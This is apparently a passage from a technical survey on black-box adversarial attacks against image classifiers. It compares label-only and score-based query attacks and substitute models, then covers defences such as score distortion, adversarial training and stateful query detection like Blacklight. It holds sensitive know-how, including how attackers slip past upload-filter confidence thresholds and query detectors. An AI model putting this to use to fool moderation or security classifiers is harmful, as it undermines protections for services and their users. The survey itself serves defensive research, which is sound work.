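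By their formulas, 200 random directions on a 224 × 224 photograph give an expected cosine of about 0.03 with the true gradient. Suppose the substitute's direction has a cosine of 0.2. Giving it the same weight as each random direction raises the combined cosine to only 0.04, while the best possible weighting would give about 0.20. To find that weighting, the attacker has to know how steeply the distance changes along each direction. Ma and colleagues note that with scores this would only require comparing values, but with labels each distance takes a binary search. Their better method, Prior-OPT, therefore spends the extra queries selectively and weights each substitute by its measured quality.

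The gain can be considerable. Gradients from substitutes more than doubled the success rate that ARS-OPT had reached on CLIP, for example.

### Retraining the substitute during the attack

A query attack also produces many labelled images, which the attacker can use to improve the local models. Suya and colleagues retrained their local models this way, with mixed results. On MNIST, the combined attack with NES then needed 671 queries instead of 1,000. On CIFAR-10 it needed 427 instead of 340, and the share of examples that transferred immediately fell from 65.6% to 40.7%. They suspect that the images from a search are too similar to one another to be good training data.

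That similarity matters less if the substitute only has to be right around one image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train a new substitute for each image they attack. They take the 300 or so natural images nearest to it from a pool of 10,000, have the target label them, and train a small network on the replies. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Make an adversarial example on the substitute.
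2. Query the target with it, and stop if the target is fooled.
3. Otherwise, add the failed example and the target's reply to the training set and retrain.
4. Shrink the region in which to look for the next example, to just under the distance between the last two.

They prove that this must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, assuming that the attack on the substitute always finds an adversarial example. The substitute learns the correct class for each failed example, with some margin. If every example failed, the region around the last failure would eventually be so small that the substitute could not change its answer anywhere inside it. The attack on the substitute would then find nothing, which contradicts the assumption, so an earlier example must have fooled the target. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the assumption must fail at some point if the target has no adversarial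 example within the budget. The number of rounds can also be large, since the region may shrink by only 1% per round.

Every method in the experiments had about 500 queries per ImageNet image, so the benefit is smaller changes to the images rather than fewer queries. With labels alone, the average $\ell_\infty$ change on ResNet-50 was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best competitor and 0.361 for HopSkipJump, and changes of all these sizes are easy to see. With scores, the attack fooled the transformer ViT-B every time and Square Attack fooled it only 26% of the time. The 26% figure is suspiciously low, because Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on a ViT-B/16 and needed a median of 102 queries.

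The experiments also compare labels with probabilities in the same attack. The table gives the average $\ell_\infty$ change for 100 images, at nearly equal numbers of queries.

| Target | Labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| ViT-B on ImageNet | 0.165 | 0.144 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | 0.070 | 0.050 |

Using probabilities reduced the change by 8% to 29%. Chistyakova and Pautov also used a different loss to attack the substitute when they had probabilities, which may explain part of the reduction.

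## How much the probabilities help an attacker

The most direct way to measure how much scores help an attacker is to keep the task and the model the same and change only what the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues did this with targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using randomly chosen target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The last column of the table is the median number of queries divided by the number used for each gradient estimate.

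| Reply | Photographs | Success | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Estimates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 230 |
| Top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | 990 |
| Top class only | 100 | 90% | 2,700,000 | 2,500 | 1,080 |

By these medians, an attacker who sees only labels needs about 230 times as many queries as one who sees every score, but much of that gap comes from differences between the algorithms. The attack that used only the top score took about four times as many steps as the attack that used every score, because it started from a picture of the target class. It had to reduce the distance to the original picture from 0.5 to 0.05, by at most 0.001 at a time, which takes at least 450 steps.

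The label-only attack took about as many steps as the attack with the top score. It needed 54 times as many queries, almost entirely because it used 50 noisy copies of the image to compute each proxy score. This was one of the first label-only attacks on a large network, and later ones don't use these copies. The difference between 90% and 93.6% means little, since a success rate measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of about 3 points.

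### What a label leaves out

A reply that names one of $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, or about 10 bits for 1,000 classes. Most label-only attacks use less, because they check only whether the label is one the attacker wants. This check gives one bit if both outcomes are equally likely and nothing if the attacker already knows the outcome, as with small steps far from the decision boundary. A single probability with four decimals can carry about 13 bits, and it changes with the input almost everywhere.

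However, an attack needs little information. The gradient of an ImageNet photograph has more than 150,000 signs, so learning them all at one bit per query would take more than 150,000 queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) fooled Inception-v3 with a median of 148 label-only queries. The attacker can leave most of the signs unknown because the attack is untargeted and many directions lead to some wrong class.

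Probabilities let an attacker find the boundary with far fewer queries. In the earlier HopSkipJump example, the attacker searched the line between $(0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$, a "cat", and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.0)$, a "dog". The probabilities of "cat" at the two ends are 0.60 and 0.17, which correspond to $z = 0.4$ and $z = -1.6$. Since $z$ changes at a constant rate along the line, it reaches zero a fifth of the way along, at $(0.5, 0.2, 0.42, 0.52)$. With probabilities, an attacker can calculate this point exactly from two queries, while a binary search with labels takes about 20. A neural network's scores do not change at a constant rate, so an attacker would need a few more queries to find its boundary.

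### Labels right beside the boundary

Once the attacker is on the boundary, labels are nearly as useful as scores for finding the best direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's margin (positive for wanted labels) at that point, scaled to length 1. The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ in $d$ dimensions, with every entry from a standard normal distribution, and takes a small step along each. The change in the score is proportional to $g \cdot u_b$, and the label reveals only its sign. The two estimates are

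$$\hat g_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (g \cdot u_b)\,u_b, \qquad \hat g_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \text{sgn}(g \cdot u_b)\,u_b$$

Each estimate has a useful part along $g$ and a random part at right angles to it. The number $s = g \cdot u_b$ is itself standard normal. The useful part therefore has an average length of $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 1$ with scores and $\mathbb{E}|s| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with labels. The random part is the same size in both cases. In each of the other $d-1$ dimensions it is an average of $B$ numbers with variance 1, so its squared length is about $(d-1)/B$. The cosines with the true gradient follow:

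$$\cos_{\text{score}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/B}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{d}}, \qquad \cos_{\text{label}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(d-1)/(2B)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{B}{d}}$$

With 100 directions, the cosine for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.18 with scores and 0.14 with labels. For a 224 × 224 photograph, it is 0.026 with scores and 0.021 with labels. To reach the same cosine as with scores, a label-only attacker needs $\pi/2$ (about 1.6) times as many directions. The formula for labels is the one Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for HopSkipJump. It also agrees with the cosine of about 0.03 that Ma and colleagues' formulas give for 200 directions on a photograph of this size.

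The result assumes that the point lies exactly on the boundary, that the steps are short enough for the margin to change linearly, and that the replies contain no noise. The short forms also require $B$ to be much smaller than $d$, but more than a few. With a single direction, scores give no advantage, because either attacker can only keep the direction or reverse it.

The factor of 1.6 is a ratio of numbers of directions. It is also the ratio of queries if the score-based attacker queries each direction once. But NES queries each direction both ways, so it uses $2B$ queries for $B$ directions, where the label-only attacker at the boundary uses about $1.6B$ queries.

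The noisy copies in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues were therefore also wasteful. Fifty labels in one direction give at best one exact score, while spreading them over 50 directions gives the equivalent of about $50/1.6 \approx 32$ exact scores. The design of that early attack could thus account for a factor of about 30.

### Labels a little further away

The advantage of scores grows quickly as the attacker moves away from the boundary. Let $c$ be the distance to the boundary divided by the typical distance that a random step moves towards it or away from it. If the attacker subtracts the average reply, as HopSkipJump does, the same calculation gives the number of directions needed with labels, relative to scores, as

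$$\frac{\Phi(c)\,(1-\Phi(c))}{\varphi(c)^2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $c$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $c$.

| Distance $c$ | Steps that change the label | Directions needed, relative to scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 1,800 |

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result in the HopSkipJump paper. The share of steps that cross the boundary is at most $(2/c)\,e^{-c^2/2}$, which shrinks faster than exponentially as $c$ grows. HopSkipJump therefore returns to the boundary in every round, even though the binary search this requires takes about a fifth of the first round's queries on a 224 × 224 photograph.

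### Optimization from comparisons

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives a general theory of how much an optimizer loses if it can compare values but not read them. The optimizer searches for the minimum of an unknown function. In one version of the problem, each query returns the function's value at a point plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the other, each query returns only which of two points has the lower value, and the answer may be wrong.

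With noisy values, no method can guarantee an average error below about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/T}$ after $T$ queries. Jamieson and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only comparisons, with the same kind of noise, and reaches an error of about $\sqrt{d^3\sigma^2/T}$. Both errors are proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error takes four times as many queries with either kind of reply. With noisy gradients, it takes only twice as many. In this theory, replacing comparisons with values does not change how fast the error falls as queries increase, whereas using gradients does.

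The theory gives limited reassurance for images. The two formulas differ by a factor of $d$ in the error, and so by $d^2$ in the number of queries, which is about 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image. This gap is between the algorithm's guarantee and a limit that no algorithm can beat, so having only comparisons could require far fewer extra queries than the gap suggests. The proof also assumes that the function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which is not true of a neural network's loss.

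A label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so it does not compare two losses either. The theory fits ray searches such as Sign-OPT better, since they use labels to compare two directions. Wang and colleagues calculated how many queries such a comparison takes. Their attack queries both directions at the same distance, chosen so that each has an even chance of fooling the target. If exactly one does, it is the better direction. If the two chances are independent, this happens half the time, so the attacker needs two attempts on average, or four queries. In tests on six networks, the attack used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, compared with about 10 for the binary search in RayS. An attacker with scores could compare the two directions' margins with one query for each, or two in total.

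### When labels beat the top score

An attacker who receives the top score also receives the label, so they can ignore the score and run a label-only attack. The best possible top-score attack is therefore at least as good as the best possible label-only attack. Among published attacks, however, label-only attacks sometimes outperform top-score ones. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, comparing their own top-score version of Square Attack, the top-score attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and SignFlip, which uses only labels.

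This version of Square Attack starts from a picture of the target class, as the older top-score attack does, but clearly outperformed that attack as the number of queries grew. SignFlip, which doesn't use the score, beat this version of Square Attack over most of the query range.

The calculation for the boundary suggests why. A top-score attack of this kind must keep the target class on top while it approaches the original, so it is near the boundary for much of the search, where a score gives the attacker little more information than a label. A better search procedure can easily outweigh that small advantage. The experiment shows that existing attacks make poor use of the top score, but it doesn't show that the score is useless. Suya and colleagues expect better attacks to gain a lot from it.

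The full vector makes a much bigger difference for targeted attacks. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with the full vector almost always succeeded. The adapted Square Attack succeeded more than 30% of the time, though it is unclear from the paper after how many queries. With the full vector, the attacker can see the target class's score rise from the first query, long before that class reaches the top.

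Suya and colleagues point out that most score-based untargeted attacks need only the correct class's score, so the top score is nearly as useful to the attacker as the full vector of probabilities.

### Why success rates and distances do not match up

Published attacks are harder to compare, because papers on score-based attacks usually report success within a fixed budget, while many papers on label-only attacks report the size of the change to the input.

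Even BlackboxBench uses different measures for score-based and label-only attacks when it plots progress against the number of queries. Zheng and colleagues plot the success rate for the 16 score-based attacks, and the mean squared change to the image, with the success rate held at 100%, for the 13 label-only attacks. They vary the perturbation budget only for the score-based attacks, arguing that it does not apply in the same way to a search that begins on the far side of the decision boundary.

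A median distance gives one point on the success curve. In the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test of HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. At a budget of 0.05, the success rate therefore passed 50% somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but we can't tell from the medians whether it had reached 60% or 95% by 5,000. Converting a success rate into a median distance is no easier. Square Attack changes nearly every pixel by the most the budget allows, so we can't infer the smallest change that would have worked from the size of its changes.

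Suya and colleagues observe that attacks which estimate gradients tend to be better at minimizing the change to the input, while other attacks tend to be better within a fixed perturbation budget, especially under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A difference in results between label-only and score-based attacks can therefore come from their search methods rather than from access to scores.

Average query counts can mislead even when the budget is the same. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries and RayS 1,244, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% of the photographs and RayS on 98.8%. The averages must leave out failed attacks, since each failure would have counted as up to 10,000 queries. The 12.7% looks too low, for the same reason as HopSkipJump's figures in the DPAttack tests. Mahmood and Rathbun likewise argue that success rates are comparable only when the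 attacks rest on the same assumptions about the attacker.

### Query counts under similar conditions

Some results allow a rough comparison. Wang and colleagues tested ADBA-md, the stronger version of their label-only attack, under the conditions used for Square Attack: 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Both attacks were untargeted, and each succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on the two networks used in both tests.

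| Target | Square Attack (all scores), average | Median | ADBA-md (labels), average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 24 | 377 | 148 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 686 | 273 |

Attacks using only labels needed 2 to 9 times as many queries on average as attacks using probabilities, and the median was 6 to 25 times as high. These ratios are approximate because the attacks were tested on different random samples of photographs.

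Part of the difference comes from how the attacks start. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of photographs with the first query, before the attacker had used any score. ADBA-md starts by brightening every pixel equally, which is much less effective. DPAttack, which starts from patterned noise and uses only labels, fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of photographs within 50 queries at the same budget. Its median number of queries is therefore at most 50, less than five times Square Attack's 11.

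The gap is wider in targeted attacks. In Chen and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ test on ResNet-50, the median distance for targeted HopSkipJump was 0.219 after 5,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000. If the distance kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach 0.05 after about 50,000 queries. That extrapolated figure is about one fiftieth of the 2.7 million queries that the first label-only attack needed to reach the same distance on Inception-v3. Attacks that use all the scores have improved too, and Square Attack's median for the targeted task on Inception-v3 was 2,859 queries. On these figures, the gap between labels and full scores has shrunk from a factor of 230 to about 20.

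A good substitute model can reduce the number of queries as much as the scores do. In BlackboxBench, the best label-only attack (CISA) and the best score-based attack (MCG) both use substitutes. Suya and colleagues tested an attacker who had all the scores and four substitute models. Square Attack alone averaged 2,317 queries. The average fell to 117 when they first tried adversarial examples made on the substitutes and ran Square Attack only where those failed.

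For attackers who rely mainly on transfer, the target's replies may add little. *TransferBench*, a newer benchmark, tested attacks that use groups of substitutes in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that refining them with queries to the target brought little or no benefit. This is compatible with the result for Square Attack, because Square Attack runs a complete search on each image that fails to transfer.

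### What scores make possible and what they make cheaper

For an attacker who wants a misclassification, probabilities mostly reduce the number of queries needed. The same altered images fool the model whether or not it returns probabilities, and an attacker can check any one of them with a single label-only query. Given enough queries, label-only searches also find changes about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model, as the Boundary Attack did on ResNet-50.

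The full probability vector also lets a targeted attacker start from the original image, without an example of the target class. With labels alone, or with only the top score, the attacker first needs an input that the model already assigns to that class. Such an input is easy to find for "dog" but harder to find for a face recognizer, where the class is a particular person and the attacker may have no photograph of them. Trying random images is unlikely to produce one if the model has thousands of classes.

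Scores also show how confident the target is. Suppose a system blocks an upload only if its classifier is at least 90% sure the image is forbidden. An attacker who sees the probability can stop as soon as it falls below 90%, even if "forbidden" is still the top label. An attacker who sees only the top label cannot tell when that happens and may change the image more than necessary. No number of label-only queries would locate the 90% threshold, because labels cannot reveal the scale of the model's scores.

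## Defences that hide scores, harden the model or detect queries

The simplest defence against an attacker who uses scores is to stop returning them. The attacker then needs more queries, but the same altered images still fool the model. The defender has to retrain the model to make it resist those images. The defender can also try to detect the attack from its queries and interrupt it.

### Changing the reply

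| What the service does | Cost to honest users | Attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only labels | No confidence values | Label-only searches, substitutes trained on labels, transfer |
| Rounds the scores | Less precise confidence values | The same, and score-based attacks with larger steps |
| Adds noise to the scores | Less accurate confidence values | The same, and score-based attacks that average out the noise |
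| Adds noise to the input | Some wrong labels | Transfer, and searches designed for noisy replies |
| Shifts the scores to mislead a search | Confidence values that are wrong by a limited amount | Label-only searches, substitutes trained on labels, transfer |

Hiding the scores most affects users who treat uncertain answers differently, for example by sending them to a person for checking. Rounding the scores to two decimals would hardly affect these users, but it also does little to hinder attackers.

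Noise has a similar problem, because an attacker can average it out with more queries, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. If the service adds fresh noise to every reply, averaging $k$ replies divides the error by $\sqrt{k}$. In the earlier example, noise of 0.001 in the scores caused an error of about 7 in a slope of 0.48. The attacker would need about 220 repeats to reduce the error to the size of the slope, or could take larger steps instead.

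Adding noise to the input also makes labels near the decision boundary unreliable, which hinders label-only searches, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) observe this drop in accuracy for one such defence.

### Scores that mislead a search

Most score-based attacks try to reduce the correct class's margin over its closest competitor. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) proposed a defence, AAA, that alters the scores so that progress looks like failure. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the margin $m$ within each interval:

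$$D(m) = 2\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - m$$

The label stays the same because the reported margin never becomes negative. The same module can also correct the model's confidence values, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Honest users might therefore get better confidence values than without the defence.

AAA's weakness is that its changes follow a regular pattern. A later version with a smoother pattern kept accuracy at 61.7% under an ordinary attack on ImageNet, but Fu and colleagues reduced this to 41.5% with an attack adapted to the defence. Their own method, Dashed Line Defense, divides each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every other strip and rises in the rest. The table shows both defences with $\tau = 0.2$, as an attacker reduces the true margin in two steps.

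| True margin | Reported by AAA | Reported by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.509 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.445 |
| 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.481 |

With AAA, both steps seem to make things worse. With Dashed Line Defense, the first step seems to help and the second seems to hurt, so the attacker cannot correct the error by reversing every comparison. The reported margin differs from the true one by at most $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ may protect the model better but also gives honest users less accurate scores.

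Javeri and colleagues choose the altered scores by looking at the gradient they would reveal. If $f$ is the true margin, $\tilde f$ the reported one, and $F$ and $\tilde F$ the true and reported probability vectors, the defence looks for scores that

$$\text{minimize } \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \quad \text{subject to } \|F(x) - \tilde F(x)\|_1 \le \xi$$

while keeping the top label. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all the probabilities, and $\xi$ is the most that the defender allows. When the product of the two gradients is negative, a small step that seems to reduce the margin along the reported gradient actually increases it. The defence uses no randomness, so repeating a query gives the attacker nothing to average. However, it needs the model's gradients, whereas Dashed Line Defense needs only its outputs.

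Javeri and colleagues report stronger protection than earlier defences against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy. They also say the defence provably slows attacks that estimate gradients. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and the defence raises this limit. A higher limit allows the attack to be slower but doesn't prove that it is, so the experiments are better evidence.

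All of these defences leave the label unchanged, so each "neither helps nor harms" against a label-only attack, as Fu and colleagues say of their own method. Altering the scores is therefore at best as effective as withholding them.

Stronger distortion can make the scores nearly useless. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) studied a different threat, in which the attacker uses scores to find out whether an example was in the training data. Flattening the scores weakened two such attacks, but the model's confidence then differed from its accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points. A third attack, which used the top three scores, worked as well as before.

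### Hiding the gradient

Gradient masking can mislead even an attacker who knows all the model's parameters, but it does not correct the model's errors. Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can get around it by training a substitute model on the target's labels.

Defensive distillation, one of the defences they tested, trains a network on the probabilities produced by another network. During training, both networks divide their logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. After training, the defender sets $T$ back to 1, which makes the logits about $T$ times larger and pushes the probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

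For example, multiplying the weights and bias of the four-pixel cat-or-dog model by 100 raises $z$ from 0.4 to 40 for the original image. The probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. The computed gradient, $-(1-p)w$, is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method would leave the image unchanged. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, so the earlier adversarial example, $(0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5)$, still gets the label "dog". A substitute trained on the labels would have an ordinary gradient, which an attacker could use to find that example.

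Papernot and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits at distillation temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected the target when they applied the fast gradient sign method directly to it, but examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled the target at every temperature.

### Adversarial training with small and large budgets

Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. After each batch of ordinary digits, they trained the target on a batch altered with the fast gradient sign method. They then attacked the target using its own gradient and, separately, using a substitute.

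| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Success with the target's gradient | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With a training budget of 0.15, the target's own gradient was less useful for attacking it than a substitute's. Training had made the gradient misleading without removing the adversarial examples that the substitute could find. With a training budget of 0.3, attacks of size 0.3 almost always failed, whether they used the target's gradient or the substitute's. At size 0.4, attacks using the target's gradient worked again and did better than those using the substitute's, as one would normally expect. Papernot and colleagues conclude that defenders should train against changes of a realistic size instead of very small ones.

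The low rates at 0.3 are weak evidence of general robustness, because both attacks used the same one-step method as the training. How the adversarial examples are added during training also matters. On Google's prediction service, Papernot and colleagues could not generate new ones at every step, so they occasionally added large batches. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the altered ones.

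### Black-box attacks as a test of defences

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also run any black-box attack. If a black-box attack fools a model more often than a gradient attack with the same budget, the gradient attack must have missed adversarial examples, and gradient masking is a likely reason. In cryptography, a system that is secure against a stronger attacker is also secure against a weaker one. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that tests of machine learning defences don't support the same inference, because a gradient attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds.

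They tested nine defences, most of them published at leading conferences, against attacks that included some using substitute models trained on the defended model's labels. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. Their strongest attacker had all the target's training images, far more than the hundred or so digits that Papernot and colleagues started with.

Square Attack is particularly useful for finding masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that penalize certain patterns in the logits during training. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

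| Defended model | Gradient attack, one run | Gradient attack, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, both defences looked fairly robust against a single gradient attack. The gradient attack needed up to 10,000 restarts from random starting points to find about as many errors as one run of Square Attack.

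Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, the standard test for robust image classifiers, along with three attacks that use the gradient. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its creators retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found that most of the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

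AutoAttack can miss errors too. One model with an unusual architecture on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, kept 18.50% accuracy under the standard test. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one further gradient attack reduced this to 7.40%.

### How robust models are now

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0.0%. The best-known early adversarially trained model, from 2018, scored 44.04% under attack. Another recent model scored 75.28% in the standard test, but a gradient attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench classified 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

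These limits apply to any attacker with the same budget, whether the service returns labels or probabilities. Unlike hiding the scores, adversarial training therefore also protects against label-only searches and transfer attacks. The figures are only upper estimates of robustness, since a better attack could find more errors.

The main drawback for honest users is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column of the table uses only models for which the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture was available.

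| Test | Mean accuracy, ordinary images | Mean accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The top CIFAR-10 model does better than these averages, and is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended network on RobustBench. But it is a much larger network, trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison was 99.5% accurate.

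### Limiting queries

A service can also limit how many queries each user sends. With a limit of 1,000 a day, the median targeted Square Attack on Inception-v3 would take three days, and a targeted attack using only labels would take about 50 days if it needed 50,000 queries. Hiding the scores therefore makes a rate limit more effective. But attackers can open several accounts, and Papernot and colleagues note that a group of users can split the queries.

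A more selective approach is to look for the near-duplicates that most query attacks produce. On ImageNet, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive images in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Comparing each new image with every earlier one would be too slow for a busy service, so their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints:

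1. Round the pixel values to steps of 50 on the 255-point scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret random value and apply a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random and cannot be reversed.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
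5. Flag the query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value changes at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, that replaces less than one of the 50 hashes, so the two images still match. Unrelated photographs share very few hashes. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

Blacklight rejects the queries it flags instead of banning the account, because a banned attacker could continue from another account and a single false alarm would lock out an honest user. Rejecting queries stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly every attack query. The table compares Blacklight with an earlier detector, Stateful Detection, on CIFAR-10.

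| Attack | Reply it uses | Queries flagged by Stateful Detection | Queries flagged by Blacklight | Average queries until Blacklight detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 2 |
| ECO, a search without gradient estimates | Scores | 1.8% | 99.6% | 2 |
| NES adapted to labels | Labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.0% | 68.8% | 28 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1.7% | 96.4% | 6 |

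Blacklight caught fewer of the Boundary Attack's queries, probably because this attack starts far from the original and makes slow progress. Stateful Detection cleared its records after each detection to save computing time, which explains its low figures. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against Stateful Detection 78% to 100% of the time. Across four datasets, none of these attackers succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. This result is weak for some attacks, because even without a defence, fewer than half of the label-only NES attacks on ImageNet finished within that limit.

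Blacklight is less effective against attacks that need very few queries. To simulate more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only 10 evenly spaced queries from each attack. Blacklight still detected 95% of the score-based NES attacks and 91% of the HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary Attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks. If an adversarial example transfers on the first try, Blacklight has no earlier query from the attack to compare it with.

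Later attacks adapted to detectors of this kind have reduced the protection they offer.

### Using the scores to detect an attack

Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as stills from a security camera. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore also checks how the scores change over time. It first groups similar queries. Once a group has at least 15, it takes each query's score for the class predicted for the first image and uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether later scores depend on earlier ones. In an attack they usually do, because the attacker uses previous replies to choose each query. The scores for camera stills mostly vary without a trend.

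Returning only labels to users does not weaken this test, because the defender can still use the scores that the model computes internally.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10, honest queries flagged | ImageNet, attack queries flagged | ImageNet, honest queries flagged |
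|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Li and colleagues had reported false alarms on less than 0.1% of honest queries, but their test images were unrelated to one another. Camera stills made up 29% of the honest queries in the newer test and caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. A service with less repetitive traffic should see fewer of them. Even so, a service with a 6% false alarm rate would reject 60,000 of every million honest queries.

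The new detector is also slower to react. It identified attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, needed a median of 24 queries to fool an undefended Inception-v3 and 11 to fool a ResNet-50. Many untargeted attacks that use scores would therefore succeed before the detector identified them.

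## What deployed systems return and what an attack costs

Most of the query counts so far come from researchers who attacked models on their own computers, where queries are free and unlimited, although papers on black-box attacks often call their methods practical. A company that sells access to a model decides how much of the model's output to return, charges for each image and limits how fast anyone can send them. The operator of a website that filters uploads may also suspend users who keep sending forbidden images.

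### What the services return

Google Cloud documents that its Vision service returns ten general labels per image by default, such as "dog" or "snow", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its ratings for unsafe content are much coarser. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the service rates an image in five categories, including "adult" and "violence", on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

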